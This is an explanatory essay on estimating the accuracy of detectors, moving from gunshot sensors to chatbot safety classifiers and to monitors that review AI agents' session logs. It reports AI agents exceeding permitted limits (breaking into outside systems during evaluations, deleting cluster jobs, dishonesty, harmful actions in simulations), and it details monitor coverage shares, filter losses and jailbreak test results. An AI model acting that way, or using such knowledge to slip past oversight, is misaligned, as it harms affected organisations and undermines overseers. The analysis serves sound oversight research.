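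SoundThinking says that evidence is just as hard to collect after an emergency call. If so, at most about a third of the alerts without a call were real gunfire, even if every caller was right. The true share could be higher, because people may be more likely to call about shootings with victims, which are easier to confirm. CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville* reports that in Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, at most 24% of alerts without an emergency call could be linked to confirmed gunfire. This figure also depends on what officers found.

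The Durham study also found that ShotSpotter alerted police to 60% of the confirmed shootings and to 26 of 52 serious incidents, while callers reported 50 of the 52. The vendor's accuracy figure excludes indoor shots and small-calibre weapons, which may explain part of the gap. The vendor, SoundThinking, says in *CSU findings affirm ShotSpotter’s accuracy and value* that a two-year study by Cleveland State University showed the system detecting and locating gunfire accurately.

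New York's contract requires the number of alerts to be at least 90% of alerts plus missed shootings, whether or not the alerts are right, so false alerts make the target easier to reach. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90%.

The agent company will have undecided cases too, since some logs don't show whether a customer had approved an action. Suppose staff can't decide on 15 of the 300 sessions they read in the middle band. Counting all 15 as bad instead of harmless raises the detector's precision only from 8.4% to 12.9%. If they also can't decide on 15 of the 3,000 sessions they read in the low band, those 15 represent 4,950 sessions in the stream, and the estimated recall could be anything from 15% to 100%.

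## Classifiers that screen chatbot conversations

AI companies run detectors, usually called classifiers, on chatbot conversations. Some block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and others estimate how many users are in distress. Because staff read only a tiny fraction of the conversations, companies often publish the share of conversations flagged and treat it as a false-positive rate.

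### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. One classifier checks what the user asks and another checks the answer as Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange. Sharma and colleagues trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

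An early version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for public use. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude without the classifiers. That difference is about 19 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points.

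The 19 extra refusals could include correct ones. But people who want help with chemical weapons are so rare that 5,000 random conversations would probably include very few or none, so almost all of the 19 were probably false positives. The rate of extra refusals also depends on how much the company forbids. It was about 1.74% when the constitution also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

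### What the 0.05% measures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The first stage, which uses little compute, checks Claude's internal activity while Claude writes an answer and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier that uses more. The system flags an exchange based on both stages' scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage.

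Cunningham and colleagues give two accounts of when they measured the 0.05% flag rate. According to the main text, it comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic but can't block anything, yet they define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. The caption of an appendix chart comparing four systems instead describes refusal rates from the first week after deployment. That description may fit only the three earlier systems, but Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference.

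Whether the classifier runs live or in shadow mode could affect the result. When a live classifier blocks a request, the user may rephrase it and trigger a second flag. A shadow classifier only records its flags, so it doesn't change what the user does next.

Here are the flag rates of the four systems, with the results of tests in which outsiders tried to get past each one for money:

| System | Flag rate on live traffic | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses found |
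|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| January 2026 system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system, whose 2025 figure was 0.38%. The 0.38% is a share of conversations and includes only refusals that the classifiers added, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries and apparently includes requests that Claude would have refused anyway. The drop from the rebuilt 2025 design in the table is about a third, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. Much of the 87% must therefore come from something other than the final design, such as different thresholds, traffic or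 denominators.

The live flag rate was also hard to set in advance. Cunningham and colleagues chose the thresholds for the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### When a flag rate can stand in for a false-positive rate

As the agent company found, the flag rate is in effect an upper limit on the false-positive rate when positives are rare, and a good estimate only if nearly all flags are wrong. The table below shows what two flag rates would mean for different numbers of correct flags:

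| Correct flags per 100,000 items | False flags at a 0.38% flag rate | Precision | False flags at a 0.05% flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 379 | 0.3% | 49 | 2% |
| 10 | 370 | 3% | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 340 | 11% | 10 | 80% |

At a flag rate of 0.38%, the false-positive rate is between 0.34% and 0.38%, so it hardly matters which row is true. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.05%. The fewer harmless requests a classifier flags, the worse its flag rate is as an estimate of its false-positive rate. Anthropic could still truthfully say that the system flags at most about 0.05% of harmless queries.

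The flag rate doesn't determine precision either. In this table, precision ranges from 2% to 80% at a flag rate of 0.05%. Reviewers could distinguish these cases by reading 200 randomly chosen flagged exchanges, provided that they can recognise a dangerous request.

Estimating how many dangerous requests get through takes different evidence. Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 system on jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds they had left out of the training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of them, while Claude alone blocked 14%. Recall on real attacks could differ.

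For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious weakness whenever a tester's method got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the rebuilt 2025 design and five per million in the new system. Chance could explain the difference, because they found only one weakness in the new system. If both systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The rate also isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic, because it depends on the testers' skill and how they worked.

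### How false flags fall on particular users

The average false-flag rate over all traffic can be very low even if the classifier regularly blocks people in one profession. Suppose 1% of queries come from biologists and chemists, and all the false flags fall on them. An overall false-flag rate of 0.05% would then mean the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of their queries.

Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of the conversations in addition to those Claude had already refused, nine times the increase on general traffic. A few of these blocks may have been correct, because the model that selected the conversations checked only whether they concerned chemistry.

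Exam questions avoid that problem because their origin makes them known negatives. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A research chemist's requests are probably more like the GPQA questions than like average traffic, though few chemists send a chatbot mostly exam questions.

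Two classifiers can also have the same overall flag rate but affect scientists differently, which a company would miss if it compared only the overall rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their internal check and their separate classifiers to the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat, but the internal check flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Filters on later 2026 models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

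That rate is per session, while the 0.05% is per query, so it isn't necessarily a hundred times worse. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session with 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The real filters on Fable 5 were also much stricter, so the two systems aren't directly comparable.

Fewer than 5% of sessions had a block, but the blocks were very unevenly spread across topics. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a student asking about cell division could expect a block nearly every time. Anthropic chose this because it thought the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

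Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers found a way past the old one. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, which is recall on a single known technique. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no rate.

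Later updates reduced the number of flags. In August, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.1, described the same improvement as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first description covers all biology flags, right or wrong, while the second covers only one kind of false positive. Neither gives the number of flags before or after the update, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate.

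Fable 5.1 also brought new cybersecurity filters. The announcement's summary lists 60% fewer false positives, but the details say that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. If 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for this work, permitting it would have cut interventions by 40% without making the classifier more accurate.

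Those 40 interventions would not have counted as false positives under the old policy. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By this definition, a filter that stops a vaccine researcher from asking about a virus is working correctly if the policy covers virology, though the researcher would call the block a false positive. Narrowing the policy can therefore reduce the number of people wrongly blocked, as the researcher would count them, without changing the false-positive rate as Anthropic defines it.

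Anthropic expected legitimate users to be frustrated and lists safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback that Fable 5.1 addresses, but it doesn't say how many customers complained. Anthropic tells users when a filter has switched them to another model, so their complaints can help it find topics on which the filter is too strict. Complaints are a poor basis for estimating how often the filter wrongly flags conversations, since many people rephrase the question or give up instead of complaining. They also provide almost no information about misses, because someone who has obtained dangerous help has no reason to report it.

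### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It also said that a system must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish the precision or recall behind the estimates.

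Suppose that the 0.07% is simply the share of users the system flagged, or 700 in every million, and that its recall is 90%. The correction for a fallible reviewer then gives the true share for any false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate per user | 0% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flags per million users | 0 | 300 | 600 | 700 |
| Correct flags per million users | 700 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
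| True share of users | 0.078% | 0.044% | 0.011% | 0% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.03% to 0.06% cuts the estimate by three quarters, though both rates would be excellent for almost any other purpose. Recall has a smaller effect, since halving it from 90% to 45% would double each estimate.

A false-positive rate per user is also harder to keep low than a rate per message, because someone who sends 100 messages a week gives the system 100 chances to make a mistake. To keep the rate at 0.06% for such users, the system could wrongly flag only about six of every million messages they send.

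To measure a false-positive rate of 0.06% to within 0.01 percentage points, OpenAI would need about 230,000 users known to be well. It would be much easier to have clinicians read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen flagged users. They should find real signs in about 57 of them if the false-positive rate is 0.03%, and in about 14 if it is 0.06%. OpenAI would still have to estimate recall separately.

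The clinicians would probably disagree sometimes about whether a user shows signs of psychosis. Psychiatrists and psychologists disagreed on a different question when OpenAI had them rate more than 1,800 of its models' answers in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Classifier errors affect OpenAI's estimates for more common problems less. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the classifier had 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.06%, the true share would be 0.10%, a much smaller correction than for psychosis and mania.

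Anthropic has made similar estimates from about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. AllMind AI's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* reports that classifiers found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential to distort a user's actions in about one in 6,000. These are estimates of potential harm, and Anthropic didn't confirm that anyone had been harmed. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the results, but classifier errors could still change them substantially. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would account for about 13% of the flags for distorted beliefs and 60% of those for distorted actions.

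### A search of 133 million past exchanges

A company can also run a classifier over old conversations to find out whether anything went wrong while its filters were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic did this for the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. Its bioweapon filters did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the recording of flags, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts.

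It had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported |
| Red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
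| Everything else | 62 | all |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is strongest for the 62, because staff read every one, and weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none showed misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be misuse. This group deserves particular suspicion because a red-teamer has an excuse to ask for dangerous information. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself said someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and a red-teaming job would have been enough.

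How much the search shows about the rest of the 133 million exchanges depends on its recall. If it had an even chance of flagging each misused transcript outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams, then finding none makes it unlikely that there were more than four. If it had only a one in ten chance, there could have been up to 28. These limits are quite reassuring, but they assume that the search missed each transcript independently. Someone who found a way to disguise dangerous requests could have used it hundreds of times without being flagged.

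The Next Web's account mentions no random sample of the unflagged exchanges. To show that fewer than 100 dangerous exchanges remained among 133 million, staff would have had to read roughly four million and find no dangerous ones.

Anthropic could estimate recall with much less work from its red-teaming records. Testers assigned to ask about biological weapons produced transcripts that the search should have flagged, so Anthropic could count how many it did flag. This estimate might overstate recall for users who hide their intentions, but it would at least show whether the search could find open requests.

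Another Anthropic search allowed a small check of this kind. It covered about 481 million transcripts and looked for security incidents involving models with internet access. A first scan passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review, and the search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about. This is encouraging, but with only four incidents, recall could still be as low as 40%, and the incidents Anthropic had already found may be easier to detect than the ones it hadn't.

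## Monitors that read the work of AI agents

AI companies now give agents much of their own work, including safety research and the training of new models. An agent with access to that work could do serious damage, so some companies have a second model, called a monitor, read the logs of the agents' sessions and flag suspicious ones. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, calls this monitoring "offline" in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* because the monitor reads a log after the agent has acted. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about how they do it.

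### How recall shrinks along the chain

The agent company in the running example had one detector and one group of reviewers. Real monitoring has more steps. The operator decides which sessions the monitor covers, and may leave some out because of cost or because the logs contain private data. The monitor flags some of the covered sessions. A second model then discards flags that look like common false alarms, people read some of what is left, and they escalate the serious cases to colleagues who can investigate. A bad session can drop out at every step, so:

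recall of the whole chain = share covered × monitor's recall × share kept by the filter × share read × share escalated

Each factor is a share of the bad sessions that reached that step. Suppose the company's agents ran 1,250,000 sessions, of which 1,250 were bad, and the monitor covered only the million in the earlier tables. The monitor flagged 10,000 sessions, including 850 bad ones. A filter cut the 10,000 flagged sessions to 1,000 and kept 680 of the bad ones. Staff read a random half of the 1,000 and recognised 90% of the bad sessions they saw.

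| Step | Share of bad sessions that pass | Bad sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | – | 1,250 |
| Covered by the monitor | 80% | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 85% | 850 |
| Kept by the filter | 80% | 680 |
| Read by staff | 50% | 340 |
| Escalated | 90% | 306 |

The whole chain has a recall of 24%. If the company published only the monitor's recall, readers would see 85%.

The filter is still worth having because it cuts false flags from 9,150 to 320 and raises precision from 8.5% to 68%. Without it, staff would spend most of their time on harmless sessions. But like the sceptical second check in Transluce's study, it can't recover a session that the monitor missed.

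Multiplying rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer, because each step changes the mix of sessions that reach the next. The monitor flagged 665 of the 700 blatant bad sessions and 185 of the 300 subtle ones. Suppose the filter keeps 600 of those 665 and 80 of those 185. If the company tested the filter on all kinds of bad session, including those the monitor misses, it would measure a recall of about 76%. Multiplying that by the monitor's recall of 85% gives 65%, but 68% of the covered bad sessions reach a person. That 68% is an average of two very different rates, 86% for blatant sessions and 27% for subtle ones. A better test is to put known bad sessions in at the start and count how many reach a person.

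### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026, after using it for five months, across tens of millions of sessions. IT Brief UK reports that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rarer, more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal. OpenAI also says that the monitor covers 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people review the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

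If there were at least 20 million sessions, the monitor raised moderate alerts on at most 0.005% of them, so its false-positive rate for these alerts can't be much more than 0.005% of harmless sessions. This limit doesn't include any false alarms at lower severities.

Precision is unknown, and the deliberate tests make it harder to work out. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and 100 of the other 400 were correct. Precision would be 70% if the tests were counted as correct alerts, but only 25% on real work. A reviewer would need the second figure to judge how far to trust an alert about a colleague's agent. No one outside OpenAI could calculate either figure unless it published the number of tests and the reviewers' verdicts on the other alerts.

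As with Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats, the absence of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is likely to flag such behaviour. If it had a 1% chance of flagging each case, almost 300 cases could have occurred without triggering an alert. The result also covers only internal coding work before the end of March, so it excludes the July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

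OpenAI's main evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't reported. Employee reports are useful because they don't depend on the monitor, much as a bank customer's report of a strange payment doesn't depend on the bank's fraud detector. GovAI objects that the result is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

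In the running example, a perfect record could be misleading. Suppose employees report 20 of the blatant bad sessions and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches 95% of blatant sessions, so there is a 36% chance that it flagged all 20. If it did, the company could truthfully say that its monitor had caught everything employees reported, even though it misses 15% of all bad sessions and 38% of the subtle ones. A perfect record is also weaker evidence when there are fewer reports. Flagging 20 out of 20 would rule out a recall much below 83% for the kind of behaviour that employees report, while flagging five out of five would be compatible with a recall of 48%.

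### How much of Anthropic's traffic the monitors cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor for employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Some employees had opted out, for example because they handled user data that needed more privacy protection than the monitor could provide. Each run also covered the session up to that point, so the monitor read more than 10% of all actions.

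By April, Anthropic had two monitors with different sampling rates. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the material the agent was responding to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these shares for most internal users:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
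| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | output | all |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | output | 5% |
| Steps where the agent takes an action, from the most common agent programs | input and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | input and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | input and output | a further 0.02% |
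| Anything the output-only monitor flags | input and output | all |

These are shares of individual steps, and a session usually has many. If the monitor has a 25% chance of sampling each step, it will sample at least one step in 94% of ten-step sessions. The monitor also reads what came before each sampled step, so Anthropic says it covers most of the input from the common agent programs.

The shares were the same in the August risk report, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A newer model had taken over the second monitor, and Anthropic added that the 0.02% sample was not consistent. About half of the text from common agent programs reached the monitor that reads both input and output, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

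If the smaller samples are random, they could also be used to estimate totals. Each bad step found in the 0.2% sample would represent 500 bad steps, and each one found in the 0.02% sample would represent 5,000. But the estimate would include only the kinds of bad steps that the monitor detects, because the monitor checks the samples. A random audit in the earlier sense would also require people to read some of the sampled steps, whether or not the monitor had flagged them.

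Anthropic has done something close to this for a related detector, which looks for bad behaviour during model training. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the model's scores. They "did not observe many important false negatives". This is more reassuring than a test on invented cases, but we can't calculate recall without knowing how many transcripts they read. If they had read 60 at random and found no misses, up to 5% of the unflagged transcripts could still have contained bad behaviour.

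When a monitor doesn't cover a session, a problem there doesn't count as the monitor's miss, even though the company has missed it. The August report describes one such session, according to ai.rud.is. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, without logging or monitoring, and one of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

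### What the filter removes

In February, the monitor flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluded common kinds of false positive and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter. The monitor's recall was 91% on 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks. It was 100% on 37 simpler sessions from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and 98% on 46 from another outside group. These results measure only the second factor in the formula for the whole chain.

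The April update describes a test in which Anthropic put five human-made transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic. The second stage passed four of them on for human attention while discarding 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads both input and output. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share passed on runs from 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test for flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

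In real incidents, the chain as a whole brought several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview to people's attention, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But in two cases where the model had inadvertently deleted many jobs on a cluster, the monitor flagged the exchange and the filter discarded the flag. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrated on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Discarding the two flags was arguably correct if only such behaviour counts as a positive, but they were misses if the aim is to detect whenever an agent seriously disregards its user's wishes.

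By August, the second stage was cutting false positives by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi's reading of the risk report, but it lost more than half of the true positives on two of the test sets. Precision after the filter depends on both of these effects and on the share of the monitor's flags that were right to begin with. If the second stage kept 40% of the true positives, the odds that a flag is right would rise by a factor of 185 × 0.4, or 74. Precision would then rise to 43% if it started at 1%, but only to 7% if it started at 0.1%.

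Lost true positives matter less if the company needs to catch only one of a model's several attempts. Anthropic argues that a model willing to sabotage its work would probably try more than once, so monitoring would likely produce some evidence of it. At the example's 24% recall, ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of causing at least one escalation. Repeated attempts help much less if a single one does irreversible damage, or if they resemble each other and the chain misses them all for the same reason. Similarly, thezvi thinks that losing true positives more or less at random would probably be fine, but that losing them in a predictable pattern would be a real problem.

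### What fifty reviews a week can establish

People at Anthropic read about 50 sessions a week in April, and the August report gives the same number. Suppose one week's 50 sessions were a random sample of the flags that survive the filter, and 30 were concerning. The estimated precision would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%. After thirteen weeks with the same share, the interval would narrow to between 56% and 64%. If none of the 50 were concerning, precision could still be as high as 6%. So 50 reviews a week are enough for a useful estimate of precision, which a company could publish every quarter.

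The 50 actions that people actually read are the ones a summarising tool picks as most concerning, so they are not a random sample. The share that turns out to be concerning would therefore be the precision at the top of the list, like the 60% in the agent company's high band, and almost no guide to the precision of the monitor's flags in general. If the monitor raised 10,000 flags in a week, as it did in February, and all 50 that people read were right, its precision could be anything from 0.5% to 100%.

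The share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors flagged, as reported in the update, gives an upper limit on their false-positive rates. The output-only monitor flagged 1.2%. The other monitor flagged 0.3% in an early version and 1% after Anthropic let it write out its reasoning before deciding. Truly dangerous behaviour is presumably rare in this traffic, so most flags must be false by that standard, and the false-positive rates are probably close to those figures.

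The change of version illustrates the trade-off between recall and precision. On one set of synthetic sessions with dangerous behaviour, recall rose from 92% to 100%. If one item in 10,000 was bad, precision would have been about 3% with the early version and 1% with the later one. Tripling the flags to catch the last 8% of bad items makes sense if the filter can remove the extra false positives with little effort and keep the extra true ones. The filter was tested on only five transcripts, which is far too few to show whether it can.

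Staff would learn much more if they spent ten of their 50 weekly reviews on randomly drawn flags that the filter had discarded. They would read 520 of these in a year. If none were concerning, staff could conclude that at most 0.6% of the discarded flags were, or about 55 a week for a filter that discards 95% of 10,000 weekly flags. This limit is loose, but it applies to real traffic. The random reviews would take a fifth of the reading time, and the other 40 reviews could still go to the most suspicious sessions.

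### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's largest search for misbehaviour followed a smaller one that had missed something. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to publish quickly.

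In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that the agent had overlooked. The first search had therefore found at most three quarters of the incidents. It failed at the coverage step, because it never scanned the transcript of the fourth incident.

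Anthropic then ran the much broader search of 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. These included all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations on other subjects and records from training. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. The search found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the four already known.

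Finding all four incidents again is a real but narrow test of both stages. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in each the model had internet access by mistake, so they are closer to four examples of one kind of incident than to four independent samples of everything that could go wrong. The check is therefore stronger evidence that few incidents of this kind remain than that few of other kinds do.

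To check the first scan by reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts, Claude would have to read about 122 million of them and find no incidents just to rule out ten missed ones. Claude could also make mistakes. It would take much less work to run the first scan on transcripts already known to involve internet access and count how many it flags. Anthropic should have many of these from the earlier search.

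Anthropic has also signed an agreement that gives METR, an outside investigator, access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, with more time if METR needs it. An outside investigator who chooses what to read can find errors that the company's own scan would repeat, as the August discovery shows, although that discovery was accidental.

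thezvi sees the incidents as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved badly, because the company found them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of the company's oversight as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the monitors' recall, because offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations in April.

### GovAI's proposals

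GovAI's main complaint is that outsiders can't judge the effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what it publishes. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught what employees caught. GovAI asks companies to publish four figures and to meet one condition:

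| GovAI's recommendation | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | 80% |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 34% (340 of 1,000) |
| Share of those that reviewers escalate | 90% |
| Time between an attack and its detection | – |
| Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones | – |

The first three figures multiply to the 24% recall of the whole chain, if the monitor covers the same share of bad sessions as of all sessions. They are a good choice because a company that reports all three can't make the product look better by loosening the monitor and tightening the filter, as it could if it reported only the first stage.

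The complaint about Anthropic is accurate for the February report but slightly too strong for the April update, which reported that four of five transcripts survived the second stage. GovAI's figures would still add a lot, because five cases are too few to estimate recall. Time to detection also matters. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January but was not detected until August, too late to prevent any harm.

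Publishing more may help future models learn about their own monitoring, and Anthropic withholds some details for this reason. Overall rates for synthetic attacks reveal much less than a description of how the monitors work, so most of GovAI's list seems compatible with that caution, though a very detailed breakdown of coverage might not be.

GovAI's figures concern missed attacks, so they would not show how many false alarms people had to read, or how often an employee had to explain an innocent session to the security team. To show this, the companies would also have to publish the share of reviewed flags that were correct.

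### Does staged misbehaviour resemble the real kind?

Real sabotage by an AI agent is so rare that companies have to test their monitors on staged examples. They can have a model write a whole session, train a model to misbehave and record what it does, or take a real session and edit in a harmful action. These are planted positives, like the actors in Chelmsford, and spectrum bias can affect them too.

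Anthropic's April results vary considerably with the source of the examples:

| Test set | Monitor | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with models trained to misbehave | output only | 3 of 3 |
| Attempts at a hidden harmful task, selected for stealth | output only | 96% |
| Single pieces of synthetic reasoning | output only | 72% |
| Synthetic sessions with dangerous behaviour | input and output | 100% |
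| Real sessions that staff had chosen for recklessness or security risk | input and output | 5 of 7 |

The same monitor has a recall of 72% or 96%, depending on the examples used to test it. The most interesting comparison is between synthetic and real sessions, in the last two rows. Seven real sessions are too few to show that real misbehaviour is harder to catch (the confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%), but the 100% recall on synthetic sessions should not be taken as the recall on real ones.

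Anthropic later tested several safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its newer offline monitors would have flagged two of the three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would also have stopped two. The security filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Catching two of three cases is compatible with a recall anywhere between 9% and 99%. The incidents are also valuable because nobody at Anthropic had thought of them in advance, and a synthetic test set can contain only the kinds of misbehaviour its makers have imagined. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave the model mixed signals about whether it was real.

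Recreating an incident doesn't fully solve this. When Anthropic simulated the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which leaves the company with fewer bad sessions to test the monitor on. It may also write about its suspicion, which could make its logs easier or harder to flag than those of real misbehaviour. Editing a harmful action into a real session avoids much of this, because most of the log comes from ordinary work. Anthropic did this in February with five sessions that had offered good opportunities for harm, and its monitor flagged all five. That result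 is compatible with any recall above about 48%, so the method would need a few hundred sessions to give a useful figure.
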